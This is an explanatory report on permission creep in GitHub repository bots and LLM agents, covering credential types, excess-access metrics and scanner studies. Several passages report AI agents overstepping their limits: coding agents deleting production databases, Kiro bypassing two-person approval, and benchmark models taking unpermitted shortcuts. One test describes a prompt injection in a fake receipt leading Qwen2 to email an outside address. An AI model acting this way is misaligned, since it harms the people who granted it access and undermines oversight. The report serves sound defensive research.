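# What research on repository bots shows about permission creep in AI agents

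## Repository bots and the permissions they run on

A repository bot is a program that works in a software project's code repository under its own account, app identity or workflow, and follows fixed rules. Most research on such bots concerns GitHub, the largest site for storing and collaborating on code. Bots there run tests, label bug reports, check licences and update dependencies, the outside libraries that a project builds on. In some projects they also merge code. Somebody has to grant them the access to the repository that these tasks require. Permission creep occurs when a program accumulates permissions, or keeps them after the need for them has ended, so that it can do increasingly more than its job requires.

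Bots are now common in software development. *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code* (2020) reports that Wessel and colleagues found bots in 26% of 351 GitHub projects with more than 2,500 stars (user bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). *The Present and Future of Bots in Software Engineering* (2022) reports that Wang and Redmiles found them in over 60% of the 1,000 most popular repositories. The samples differ, so the two figures don't give a growth rate. Most of these bots performed simple tasks in response to set events.

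LLM agents arrived in repositories more recently. In these systems, a large language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as editing files or calling GitHub. *When Bots Join the Team* (Shi and Gong, 2026) reports that coding agents now propose changes in hundreds of thousands of repositories. They gain access with the same kinds of credentials as earlier bots.

### From a library release to a merged pull request

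Dependabot, an update service that GitHub runs, checks for newer versions of the libraries a project uses. When it finds one, it changes the version number on a branch (a separate line of the code) and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone with write access can review and merge. In the Node.js repository, for instance, Dependabot proposed moving one dependency from version 6.1.0 to 7.0.1 and attached labels and a compatibility score. GitHub shows the author as dependabot[bot]. The project's maintainer (a person with authority to accept changes and configure the repository) grants Dependabot this access just by turning the service on in the repository's settings, without creating a token for it.

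Chidambaram (2025), in *Improving Bot Identification in Collaborative Software Development on GitHub*, follows one Dependabot pull request from start to finish. Opening the pull request triggered a webhook, an automatic notice to an outside system, here the code-quality service SonarQube Cloud. The service analysed the code and posted its report as sonarcloud[bot]. That identity belongs to a GitHub App, which authenticates with a short-lived installation token. In a repository that runs its tests on GitHub Actions, the same event would also start a workflow, which has its own temporary credential, the GITHUB_TOKEN, and appears by default as github-actions[bot]. In the case Chidambaram describes, a human maintainer signed in to his own account then accepted and merged the change, and Dependabot deleted its branch.

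Some projects also automate the merge. The team behind the Rust programming language uses bors, a bot account that merges a pull request's commits (saved changes) into the main branch, comments on the pull request, and updates its label. GitHub treats bors as an ordinary user. A single version number change can therefore pass through a built-in service, an app, a workflow and a bot account, each with separately granted permissions.

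### Four ways to give a program authority

GitHub offers four main routes. The table draws on its comparison of GitHub Apps with OAuth apps and on GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*.

| Route | Who grants access | How finely one can limit it | How long it lasts | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account with a personal access token | A maintainer admits the account; whoever runs the account creates the token | Classic token: broad scopes, every repository the account can reach. Fine-grained token: one owner, chosen repositories, separate permissions | Until an expiry date, which is optional, or a year without use | The account holder, or anyone who has found the token and reports it to GitHub; a maintainer can also remove the account's access |
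| OAuth app | A user, plus an organisation owner where the organisation has a policy on apps | Broad scopes, every repository the user can reach | Until someone revokes it, or a year without use | The user or the app's owner |
| GitHub App | An organisation owner or repository administrator | Chosen repositories, separate read and write permissions | Token: one hour. Installation: until someone removes it | An organisation owner or repository administrator |
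| Workflow with GITHUB_TOKEN | Whoever can change the workflow file; administrators set the default | One repository, with permissions set per workflow or per job | Until the job ends, with a ceiling of 6 hours on GitHub's machines and 24 on a project's own | Whoever can change the file or the settings |

A bot account is an ordinary personal account that a program uses, with a personal access token in place of a password. The token can never do more than the account can. In October 2022, GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens and let organisation owners require approval for each one (GitHub, 2022). GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* explains that classic tokens can reach an organisation's resources without prior approval unless the organisation has restricted them. Classic tokens are hard to retire because fine-grained tokens still cannot do everything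 they can. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists several gaps, including contributing to public repositories where the account is not a member. A bot that sends fixes to other people's projects therefore needs a classic token, which covers every repository the account can reach.

A user can authorize an OAuth app to act in their name. The app's permissions, called scopes, are coarse. GitHub gives the example of an app that only needs to read a repository's code but must request the "repo" scope, which also lets it edit the code and the repository's settings. This excess access comes from the type of credential, so even a careful developer can avoid it only by building a GitHub App instead.

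GitHub Apps start with no permissions. The developer declares a set of permissions, and the person installing the app sees and grants them. If the developer later wants more, GitHub asks the owner of each account to approve, and the app keeps its old permissions until the owner does. The app's access tokens expire after an hour, which limits the damage from a leak, but the app can request new ones for as long as it stays installed, and it stays installed after the person who set it up has left. When an app acts on behalf of a user, a request succeeds only if both the app and the user have the permission, but when it acts on its own, only the app's permissions count. This matters wherever people with less access than the app can influence what it does.

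The last way a bot can get access to a repository is through GitHub Actions, the automation system that GitHub introduced in 2018. A workflow is a file in the repository that runs when an event occurs, such as a new pull request. It consists of jobs, each of which runs its steps on a machine called a runner. GitHub describes a step as either a script or an action, which is a reusable component often written by a third party. Every job gets a new GITHUB_TOKEN, an installation token for an app that GitHub adds when someone turns on Actions for a repository.

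In April 2021, GitHub added a "permissions" key to workflow files, which sets what a workflow's access token can do (GitHub, 2021). Until then, the token had write access to much of the repository, except in runs for pull requests from forks (copies of the repository under another account). Once an author lists any permission under the key, the token loses all permissions not listed. But permissions can't be set for anything smaller than a job. Any action in a job can read the token, even if the workflow's author never passes it to that action, so a third-party action that formats text has the same permissions as a step in the same job that publishes a release.

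The GITHUB_TOKEN also has limits that lead people to use stronger credentials. To prevent endless loops, most events that it causes do not start further workflows, so if a workflow uses it to push a fix, the project's tests do not run on that fix. When a workflow needs permissions that the token cannot have, GitHub advises creating a GitHub App or storing a personal access token as a secret in the repository. A maintainer who chooses the personal access token replaces a credential that expires when the job ends with one that may last indefinitely.

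### Least privilege, and what read and write allow

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. GitHub recommends it throughout its documentation, asking app developers to request the minimum permissions and workflow authors to grant the "least required access". Applying it requires knowing what each permission allows. For example, write access always includes read access.

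GitHub calls the permission for a repository's code "contents". Read access lets a program copy the files and list the commits, and write access lets it push changes and create releases. Write access to pull requests is much narrower. It lets a program open, label and comment on them, but merging one changes the code and so requires write access to contents. GitHub's *Assigning permissions to jobs* gives adding a label as its example of what "pull-requests: write" permits. A bot that only sorts incoming pull requests therefore doesn't need write access to contents.

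GitHub has two workflow permissions with confusingly similar names. The "Actions" permission covers workflow runs, and a program with write access can cancel one. The "Workflows" permission covers the workflow files themselves. GitHub keeps it separate from ordinary write access to code because, as its *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains, a workflow file can expose a GITHUB_TOKEN whose permissions differ from those of the program that edits the file. A program that can edit workflows may therefore gain more access than its own token provides.

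Packages are the finished software that other people download and install. On GitHub, a program with read access can download packages, one with write access can upload new versions, and one with administrator access can delete them. A mistaken or malicious upload reaches everyone who installs the package, including people who have never looked at the repository.

An LLM agent works under the same list of permissions. GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's product for running agents inside workflows, uses the same "permissions" key. It gives the agent read access by default and sends its writes, such as a new issue or comment, through a separate job. A bot whose code only edits version numbers will keep doing only that, whatever else its token permits, unless the code has a flaw or someone steals the token. An agent, however, decides what to do as it runs, partly based on text that strangers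 may have written, so it might do anything the token permits. This follows from how the two kinds of program work, but finding out how often agents use permissions their task didn't call for requires evidence.

### How researchers study bots

The field that studies bots is called mining software repositories because it uses the records that projects leave in public. GitHub's public event log shows who pushed a commit, opened a pull request, commented or merged. Configuration files in the repository show what automation the maintainers set up. Neither source shows what people wanted from a bot or how they felt about the result, so researchers also use surveys and interviews.

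Shi and Gong tracked 2,991 projects from two years before each adopted its first bot to two years after. After adoption, contributors worked with the same people more often and had fewer episodes of repeatedly overwriting each other's work. Because the study has no comparison group of projects without bots, Shi and Gong say only that these changes coincided with bot adoption, not that bots caused them. They also limit their findings to predictable, rule-based bots and call any extension to more capable agents conjectural.

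Even counting bots takes work, because GitHub's API labels apps and built-in services as bots but lists bot accounts as users, just like people. Chidambaram trained a classifier to distinguish bot accounts from people by their behaviour. One of the strongest signals was the number of activity types, with a median of four for bots and ten for humans. In a test on 860 accounts not used in training, the classifier correctly identified 377 of 414 bots and misclassified 50 of 446 people as bots.

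In *Observing bots in the wild*, Chidambaram and Mens (2025) counted the humans and bots contributing to projects under NumFOCUS, a non-profit that supports more than 50 data-science projects, including NumPy and pandas. They used three months of events from 2024 and dropped contributors with fewer than ten events and accounts they could not confidently classify. That left 802 humans, 34 bot accounts, 13 GitHub Apps and 4 built-in services. The bot accounts, apps and services together made up 6% of the contributors and produced 47% of the activity.

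Bot accounts were the most numerous kind, but they worked in a median of two repositories in a single organisation, while the typical app worked across four organisations. Workflows made far more contributions than either, with github-actions[bot] alone making 89,117 of the roughly 116,000 bot contributions. Most of those were pushes in one organisation, Bioconductor, which distributes software for biologists. Without Bioconductor and one other outlier, the share of contributions made by github-actions[bot] falls from 77% to about half. The census does not list OAuth apps, presumably because GitHub shows their actions under the name of the user who authorised them.

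The census also illustrates the main blind spot of this research, which is permissions that bots hold but don't use. Five of the 13 apps only commented on pull requests in those three months. Some of them may also have had permission to push code, but researchers can't tell from the event log, because GitHub creates no public event for an unused permission. Workflows are a partial exception. In a public repository, anyone can read the "permissions" key in the workflow file, and the log of each run lists the permissions that the job's token had. If the file lacks the key, the token takes its permissions from a default in the repository, organisation or enterprise settings, as *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN* describes, and the file doesn't show which default applies. Personal access tokens are even harder to check, because GitHub reports a classic token's scopes in reply to a request that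 carries the token, which outside researchers don't have.

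## What permission creep is and how it differs from related problems

Permission creep is a change over time, so its definition compares what a program has with what it needs at different moments. Let G(t) be the set of permissions that a program holds at time t, and N(t) the set that its duties at that time require. The excess is the set of permissions it holds but doesn't need:

E(t) = G(t) − N(t)

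Permission creep is growth in this excess. It happens when a maintainer adds a permission the program doesn't need, which enlarges G(t), or when the program's duties shrink, which reduces N(t), while its permissions stay the same. In the second case, nobody changes a setting, so nothing prompts the maintainer to notice. If a bot's permissions grow only as fast as its duties, that is not creep, however powerful the bot becomes.

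N(t) has to include recurring needs. A release bot may use its write access to packages for only a few minutes each month, but it would be odd to say that permission creep begins again after every release.

Suppose a bot labels pull requests, which requires write access to them. In month 3, the maintainer also gives it write access to the project's code for a one-month migration. The migration ends on time, but the bot keeps write access to the code through month 6.

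| Month | Write permissions held | Write permissions needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Pull requests | Pull requests | None |
| 3 | Pull requests, code | Pull requests, code | None |
| 4 | Pull requests, code | Pull requests | Code |
| 5 | Pull requests, code | Pull requests | Code |
| 6 | Pull requests, code | Pull requests | Code |

By the end, the bot has accumulated three permission-months of stale access and has one leftover permission. The permission-months measure how long a thief or a faulty update could have used the access, while the leftover permission is what somebody still has to remove. If the maintainer removed it on the last day of month 6, the leftover count would drop to zero, but the bot would still have had three months of exposure.

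### Problems that resemble creep

A program can have more permissions than it needs from the start. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent used a token issued for managing internet domains that also permitted destructive actions on production systems. The token was already too broad when it was issued, so its permissions didn't need to grow to cause harm. A regular review might have caught the problem, and an expiry date would have limited how long it lasted, but the direct remedy is a narrower token.

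In privilege escalation, someone obtains access that nobody meant to give them, usually by exploiting a flaw. Permission creep needs no attacker or flaw, because someone with authority granted each permission. But it can help an attacker. In the company white paper *The Data Enclave Advantage*, Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) describe a breach at Microsoft in which intruders got into an old test account. They write that the account had gathered elevated permissions over the years, and that the intruders used these to create malicious applications and reach further into the company.

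A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. This can happen even when the program has only the permissions it needs. For example, a bot that merges pull requests needs write access to code, and an outsider may find a way to make it merge a harmful change. Removing excess permissions limits what else the outsider could do through the bot, but doesn't prevent the harmful merge.

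An agent can also exceed its instructions while using permissions it properly holds. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, that deleted a company founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study this kind of behaviour in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. Authorization drift, which is easy to confuse with permission creep, occurs when an agent oversteps the bounds of its task because extra access looks useful, with no attacker involved. In their example, a user asks for a follow-up email and the agent searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The agent already had access to both, so its use of that access expanded while its permissions stayed the same.

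Cao and colleagues wrote 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting shortcut that was not permitted, and ran 13 models on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Qwen models completed over 90% of the tasks but overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The Llama models overstepped in fewer than 18% of runs, though they completed far fewer tasks. On 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcut was usually avoidable. These rates are high partly because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. They describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

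Real incidents can be hard to classify. Wang and colleagues examined 695 reported failures of AI agents and assigned 44 of them to "overextension of delegated authority", in which a grant stays available after its original conditions have changed. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned a bug to fix. It got around a rule that two people must approve production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. By the formula above, this is mostly excess at the first grant, since Kiro had too much access from the start. Another case is closer to creep: Microsoft Copilot kept returning cached content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The 44 incidents are therefore not a count of creep, and they don't give a rate either, because the records contain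 only failures that became public.

### Measuring stale access in agents

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, apply similar bookkeeping to LLM agents, with the steps of a task in place of months. At step t, A(t) is the set of permissions that the agent could use, and P(t) is the smallest set that the step requires. Capability-Step Exposure (CSE) adds up the surplus over a task of T steps:

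CSE = |A(1) − P(1)| + |A(2) − P(2)| + … + |A(T) − P(T)|

Residual Privilege Debt (RPD) is the number of permissions that remain usable after the last step:

RPD = |A(T+1)|

For the labelling bot, CSE would be the three permission-months. But CSE is broader than creep, because it also counts permissions that a later step will need and permissions that no step ever needs. Yu and colleagues therefore use "stale-after-use exposure" as the direct measure of creep. It counts only permissions that had a use earlier in the task and have none left. RPD also needs adjusting for a bot that keeps working, because it is designed for a finished task and counts every remaining permission as surplus. The labelling bot still needs one of its two.

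For example, an agent might read a file, change a configuration, then send a message, with each step needing its own permission. If it holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unneeded permissions at each step, for a CSE of 6. If it gets each permission on first use and keeps it, the surplus is 0, then 1, then 2, for a CSE of 3. Granting permissions later removes early exposure but doesn't reduce creep, because the stale exposure is 3 either way. The read permission outlasts its use by two steps and the configuration permission by one.

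Yu and colleagues then wrote 12 workflows of four to seven steps, covering storage, communication and cloud operations. They replayed each under four permission policies, once normally and once with an added request that relied on a stale permission, for 96 runs in total. No model made any decisions in these runs. The averages for the normal runs were:

| Policy | CSE | Stale-after-use exposure | RPD |
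|---|---|---|---|
| Full Access: everything available in that domain, throughout | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Static Task Scope: everything the task needs, throughout | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Monotonic On-Demand: each permission from first use onwards | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Step Lease: each permission only during the step that needs it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from Full Access to Static Task Scope cuts CSE by more than three quarters but doesn't change stale exposure. So a team that lists what a task needs and grants only that can remove a lot of excess without reducing creep.

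The numbers follow from how Yu and colleagues built the workflows. Each step needs one new permission, and no permission is needed twice. If nobody revokes anything, a workflow of n steps produces n(n − 1)/2 units of stale exposure, which is 6 for four steps and 21 for seven. Doubling the workflow's length roughly quadruples the exposure. Step Lease must score zero because the experimenters tell it exactly which permission each step requires. The replay is a controlled check that the measures work as intended. It does not estimate how common creep is among real agents.

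In a smaller test, a model did choose the actions. Qwen2 7B, a small open-weight model, read an email, drafted a reply, sent it and archived the original. It completed this task in all 24 runs. In half of them, the model then received a fake delivery receipt with instructions to send a second message to an outside address, and it tried to do so every time. The message went out in all nine of those runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three under Step Lease. The test covered one model and one workflow, and the three repetitions of each condition produced identical choices, so it's better to treat the result as a demonstration than as an estimate of the success rate.

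A real system has no experimenter to signal when a need has ended. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes tying temporary permissions to subtasks. In its main example, a coding agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. It can get access to the second file by invoking a rule that the developers declared beforehand, but it can't create new rules. The system withdraws this access when that part of the work ends. If the agent kept it afterwards, that would be lingering authority.

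*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) raises the problem that an agent's model, memory or tools may change while its permissions and duties stay the same, and whoever approved the old version may not have approved the new one. G(t) and N(t) don't capture this problem. The paper proposes a fixed ceiling on what the agent may do under a grant. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink freely but can expand only with specified evidence.

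Both proposals depend on someone being able to revoke permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted. Most of the five commercial agents it examined offered these controls.

### How permissions build up on GitHub

When the developer of a GitHub App wants more access, each account that has installed it has to approve the request. The developer raises a permission from "No access" or "Read-only" on the app's settings page and can add a note explaining why. GitHub then emails the owners of every organisation that has installed the app.

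In *Approving updated permissions for a GitHub App*, GitHub gives administrators a one-sided warning that the app may not work as expected if they refuse the new permissions. Refusing may therefore break something the team relies on this week, while accepting carries a risk that may never materialise. This probably pushes many administrators towards accepting, though GitHub publishes no acceptance figures on that page.

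Since March 2025, GitHub has made an exception for apps that belong to an enterprise, its name for an account that groups several organisations. When such an app's permissions change, GitHub automatically accepts the change for every organisation in the enterprise. This saves work where one team runs an internal app for the whole company, but it also removes the only point at which each organisation would have looked at the request.

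When a developer removes a permission, by contrast, the change takes effect immediately in every account without approval, but the developer has to think of doing it. In *Reviewing and modifying installed GitHub Apps*, GitHub advises administrators to review their apps periodically. They can change which repositories an app can reach, suspend it or uninstall it, but the page gives no way to withdraw a single permission and keep the rest. An administrator who notices that a labelling app no longer needs write access to code can ask the developer to remove that permission, limit the app to fewer repositories, or stop using it.

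GitHub's expiry rules don't solve permission creep because they apply to tokens, and its page on expiry has no equivalent rule for unused permissions. When an app's hourly token runs out, GitHub issues the next one with every permission the app holds, unless the app requests narrower access. Personal access tokens and OAuth tokens expire after a year without use, so a bot that labels pull requests every day keeps its token valid, including the write access to code that it last used in month 3. A "contents: write" line in a workflow file gives each new job's GITHUB_TOKEN write access to code until someone edits the file.

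### What studies over time have found

To observe creep, researchers have to compare permissions held with permissions needed on at least two dates. Most studies of automation on GitHub examine a single point in time. *Granite* (2025) compares what a workflow job's token permits with what each step in the job needs, and *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) counts workflow files that declare no permissions. Such studies can show excess permissions, but not whether the maintainers granted too much at the outset or failed to revoke permissions later. Shi and Gong followed projects for four years, but they tracked how people collaborated, not what the bots were permitted to do.

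The longest record comes from phone apps. In *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, Taylor and Martinovic (2016) took seven snapshots of Google's Android app store over 20 months, covering about 1.6 million apps. They tracked permissions that guard sensitive data, such as location and contacts. On average, 13.2% of the apps updated in a given quarter added at least one of these permissions, and 7.9% removed at least one. Despite the paper's title, this measures growth in G(t) rather than permission creep, because it counts an app that requested the camera for a new camera feature the same as one that requested it for no reason.

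Wei and colleagues came closer to measuring excess. According to the summary in *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025), they followed 237 Android apps through 1,703 versions over three years and found that 90.46% of permission changes were additions. The share of apps requesting permissions they apparently didn't use also rose, and the summary gives it as 44.8%. Developers of Android apps, like developers of GitHub Apps, declare the permissions they want and someone else accepts them. That makes creep on GitHub plausible, but the tasks and the people accepting the permissions are different, so the Android percentages don't apply to GitHub.

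Cloud services offer a closer parallel, because many of the accounts there belong to programs. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) attributes the build-up of unused cloud permissions to administrators who rarely update policies to remove them, though it states this as background and doesn't measure it. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, tracked changes in the permissions of such accounts at one large customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Parisel looked for "ratchets", cycles of permission levels in which at least one change can't be directly reversed. For instance, an account might go straight from Reader to Owner but return to Reader only through an intermediate role. A ratchet pattern recurred in 18 separate observation windows. An auditor who checked such an account while it was a Reader would rate it as low-risk.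 But Parisel didn't measure what the accounts needed, so this study too shows how permissions change but not whether they are excessive.

There is some direct evidence that LLM agents accumulate authority. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, found that approvals saved by coding agents during ordinary tasks let through a growing share of later actions without a new request to the user. The user might have approved some of those actions anyway, so the finding again shows growth in what the agent is allowed to do, but not whether it needed the added permission.

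Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works on agents that carry memories, permissions and credentials from one session to the next. They found more work on accumulating and retrieving them than on governing them or giving them up. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, covered 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests for threats that build up across sessions. CreepScope appeared after that search ended, but its measurements also stop at the end of a single workflow.

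## How much access automation holds beyond what it needs

Several teams have measured how many GitHub workflows hold excess permissions, and their results range from under 1% to 99.8%. The teams studied different projects in different years, but most of the spread comes from how each defined "overprivileged".

### Workflows that declare no permissions

Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, reported the highest figure, classing 99.8% of 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories as overprivileged. By this they meant that the workflow's token could write to the repository when, in their view, it should only be able to read it. They inferred this from the workflow files, only about 900 of which had a "permissions" key. Without that key, the token had write access by default.

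The data end in July 2021, three months after GitHub introduced the key, so the 99.8% mostly reflects GitHub's default at the time and doesn't measure how many workflows had no use for write access. Many of the repositories must have had at least one workflow that used write access, because Koishybayev and colleagues found them through public events that workflows had caused. Of the roughly 900 files with the key, 38% granted more than read-only access.

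In *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Huang and Lin compared the December 2022 and September 2024 versions of 18,938 workflows from 5,246 active repositories to see whether maintainers had started using the `permissions` key. The share of workflows that declared no permissions fell from 84.7% to 74.9%, while the share that declared them separately for each job, which limits access most closely, rose from 6.3% to 9.5%. Because the study compared the same workflows at both dates, the change comes from maintainers editing them and not from newer projects that declare permissions more often.

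A file without the key isn't necessarily overprivileged, since the repository's default may be read-only. GitHub made read-only the default for new organisations in February 2023, but every repository in Huang and Lin's sample is older than that, so many probably still had the broader default. The key also doesn't guarantee that a token's access is limited, because a maintainer can use it to grant write access to everything.

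Huang and Lin used an extended version of GHAST, a scanner that Benedetti, Verderame and Merlo presented in *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2022). Benedetti and colleagues ran the original on 50 open-source projects and the repositories they depend on, and found 24,885 misconfigurations. That total is hard to use here because it combines permission problems with others, such as outdated actions.

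### Comparing tokens with what actions do

A more direct test compares the permissions a workflow's token actually has with those the workflow's actions need. *Third-Party GitHub Actions*, published by the security company Palo Alto Networks in August 2023, describes such a test on the 2,000 most-starred public projects that use GitHub Actions. The company took each token's permissions from the logs of past runs. It used PiPER, an internal tool that searches an action's source code for requests to GitHub, to estimate which permissions the actions needed.

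Palo Alto Networks found at least one overly permissive workflow in 93% of the repositories. Counting repositories instead of workflows raises the figure, because a project with ten workflows counts even if only one has too much access. The company also reports that 86% of the projects that set no permissions in their files were overly permissive, against 36% of those that did. Both rates are below 93%, so the company must have counted differently somewhere. The 36% is still useful because the maintainers of those projects had tried to limit their tokens. Some had granted permissions that didn't match what the actions needed, and others had set permissions for the whole workflow when only one job needed them.

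PiPER also estimated that about half of the 1,000 most popular actions never interact with the repository, so they don't need a token. One of them only sends notifications to Slack. Yet any action in a job can read the job's token, and Palo Alto Networks found little-known actions running with full write access in popular projects from Microsoft, Cloudflare and Airbnb.

### Four scanners on the same workflows

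Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026) show in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* how much the definition of excessive permissions matters. They ran nine security scanners on the same 2,722 workflows from public repositories of large technology companies. Four of the scanners look for excessive permissions.

| Scanner | What it flags | Workflows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| actionlint | Invalid syntax, and some write permissions set for a whole workflow | 24 (0.9%) |
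| poutine | Broad permissions in high-risk situations, such as workflows that outsiders can trigger | 47 (1.7%) |
| zizmor | Any permission that might be unnecessary or too broad, including those set for a job | 1,046 (38%) |
| scorecard | Among other things, any file that declares no permissions for the workflow as a whole | 1,600 (59%) |

Scorecard's rule is simple, so it may wrongly flag a workflow that sets narrow permissions for each job but none at the top of the file.

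Fares and colleagues then read 54 of the workflows themselves and found excessive permissions in 31. They had picked the 54 for variety, so this isn't an estimate for all 2,722, but it suggests that the two lowest counts miss many cases. They also measured accuracy on three kinds of weakness that poutine, zizmor and scorecard all cover. Excessive permissions made up 35 of the 52 confirmed cases. Poutine found 4% of the 52 and scorecard 60%. Zizmor found 71%, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Poutine's count is far too low to measure how much access workflows hold beyond their needs, though a team that wants to know which workflows an outsider could exploit today might still prefer its short list.

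### Excess inside a single job

Some excess remains even when a maintainer sets permissions as narrowly as GitHub allows. For example, a job might have three steps. The first copies the repository's code, which requires read access to contents. The second lists the files that a pull request changes, which requires read access to pull requests. The third posts corrections on the pull request, which requires write access to pull requests. The maintainer has to give the job both "contents: read" and "pull-requests: write", and all three steps get both permissions. Someone who takes over the second step can then use it to approve pull requests.

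*Granite* estimates how common overprivileged jobs are, using 12,915 jobs from 500 workflows in GitHub's most-starred repositories. It takes the permissions each action needs from a knowledge base that the security company StepSecurity maintains. A job counts as overprivileged if at least one step doesn't need a permission that another step needs. By this definition, 5,986 jobs (46.3%) were overprivileged.

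The calculation assumes that each job holds exactly the permissions its steps need between them, regardless of what maintainers set. A job can therefore count as having excess access even if maintainers gave it only the permissions it needs. The 46.3% measures the excess that arises because GitHub doesn't offer permissions for individual steps, and leaves out any unneeded permissions that maintainers add.

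The other 53.7% of jobs aren't all free of excess permissions. Under this definition, a job can't count as overprivileged if it has only one step or if the knowledge base covers fewer than two of its steps. Of the 6,175 jobs with at least two steps whose needs were known, 97% were overprivileged.

That share is so high partly because the definition counts read access. In the example, the second and third steps have permission to read the repository's contents but don't need it. If the repository is public, anyone can read its contents, so the permission gives those steps no additional access.

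To check the estimate, the Granite team selected 48 of the flagged jobs, and 39 of them ran successfully on both GitHub's standard runner software and the team's modified version. In 38 of the 39, at least one step didn't use every permission the job needed. The count fell to 14 when the team excluded read access to contents, actions and attestations (signed records of how software was built), which covers only public data in a public repository. The higher count is the better guide for private repositories, where reading the code is a privilege.

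Neither number measures prevalence, because the team drew all 48 jobs from those it had already flagged and chose them to cover as many different actions as possible. It also skipped jobs that needed secrets from outside services or a Windows or macOS machine. Scaling the 46.3% down by 14/39 to estimate the share of jobs in public repositories with excess access that matters would therefore be a mistake.

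### Enforcing permissions for each step

Granite also limits each step to its own permissions. It modifies the software that projects use to run GitHub jobs on their own machines, so that no step receives the real GITHUB_TOKEN. Each step gets a substitute token that works only while the step is running and that GitHub doesn't accept. When the step sends a request to GitHub, a separate controller identifies the step and determines which permission the request requires. If the step's approved list includes that permission, the controller inserts the real token and forwards the request. Otherwise, it blocks the request and records the refusal in the workflow's log.

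In the three-step job, an attacker who controlled the second step could still ask GitHub to approve a pull request. The controller would block the request because approval requires write access to pull requests, and that step's list allows only read access.

The lists come from trial runs in which Granite records the permissions each step uses without blocking anything. A developer then reviews and approves the lists. Granite keeps a separate list for each event that can start the workflow, because the same step may need different permissions for a pull request than for a push.

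The team tested Granite's enforcement on 42 overprivileged jobs from 20 popular repositories. On average, about six steps in each job had write access under GitHub's rules, but only one needed it. Granite removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it. In five of the jobs, no step needed write access. The team also staged ten attacks, including a backdoor in the code and a fake approval of a pull request. All ten worked on the standard runner and failed under Granite. Granite made steps about 8% slower on average.

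The 83% applies only to jobs that were already overprivileged, and it measures how many steps have access, not how many attacks were prevented. An attacker who takes over the one step that needs write access can still use that access. A malicious step can also alter files that a later step then commits with its legitimate permissions. Granite controls only the GITHUB_TOKEN, so a personal access token stored as a secret remains as powerful as before.

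### Apps on GitHub Marketplace

Outsiders can't see which permissions an app uses, so in 2026 the identity security company Offroad compared apps' permissions with their advertised purposes. Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish* reports that the company's OhAuth research project audited 1,295 listings on GitHub Marketplace, GitHub's directory of apps and actions. Of these, 346 had access to code, 183 to actions, workflows and runners, and 107 to organisation settings.

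These counts show what apps can reach, but not whether they need it. A code review app, for example, has to read code. To find excess access, the audit looked for permissions beyond an app's stated function. It flagged 677 of the 2,890 apps it examined on GitHub Marketplace and its Google Workspace counterpart, though Help Net Security gives no separate total for GitHub. Among the flagged GitHub apps, roughly 60% asked for access that was related to their function but too broad, and the other 40% or so asked for access that appeared unrelated.

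This method depends on how developers describe their apps, so an incomplete description can make a necessary permission look unrelated. Offroad also has a commercial interest in finding excessive access, and the 60/40 split comes from its chief technology officer, Philip Shteyn.

The audit found 49 AI-powered apps in the two marketplaces that had broad write access. When a user approves one of these apps, the screen shows its permissions but not how much the model will control.

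### Where the excess comes from

One cause of excess access is default settings that nobody changed. GitHub (2023) acknowledged that many workflows still had a token with full write access only because that was the default.

Some maintainers may not know that they should change these settings. *Action Required* (Kubo, Kanei and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 102 developers about other security practices for GitHub Actions, such as pinning third-party actions to an exact version. Depending on the practice, between 21.3% and 71.6% of those who hadn't adopted it were unaware of it. Others misunderstood when it applied or worried about the upkeep. The respondents were experienced users, each with at least 50 contributions related to GitHub Actions. The survey didn't cover token permissions, but they are probably not much better understood. When the researchers shared their results, GitHub replied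 that it was moving towards stronger default protections and away from relying solely on developers.

Coarse permissions also give automation excess access that even a careful maintainer can't easily remove. A maintainer could put each step of a workflow in its own job to limit its permissions, but jobs don't share files, so the workflow would have to pass data between them. Outside services have had a similar problem, as Koishybayev and colleagues found when they studied the build services Travis CI and CircleCI. Both asked for read-only access to code on the hosting sites Bitbucket and GitLab. On GitHub, they could request only the broad "repo" scope.

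Still, coarse permissions don't explain all of the excess access. Shteyn says that for many of the flagged Google Workspace apps, a narrower permission exists but the app doesn't use it. On GitHub, coarse permissions can't easily explain why some apps have access that seems unrelated to their function.

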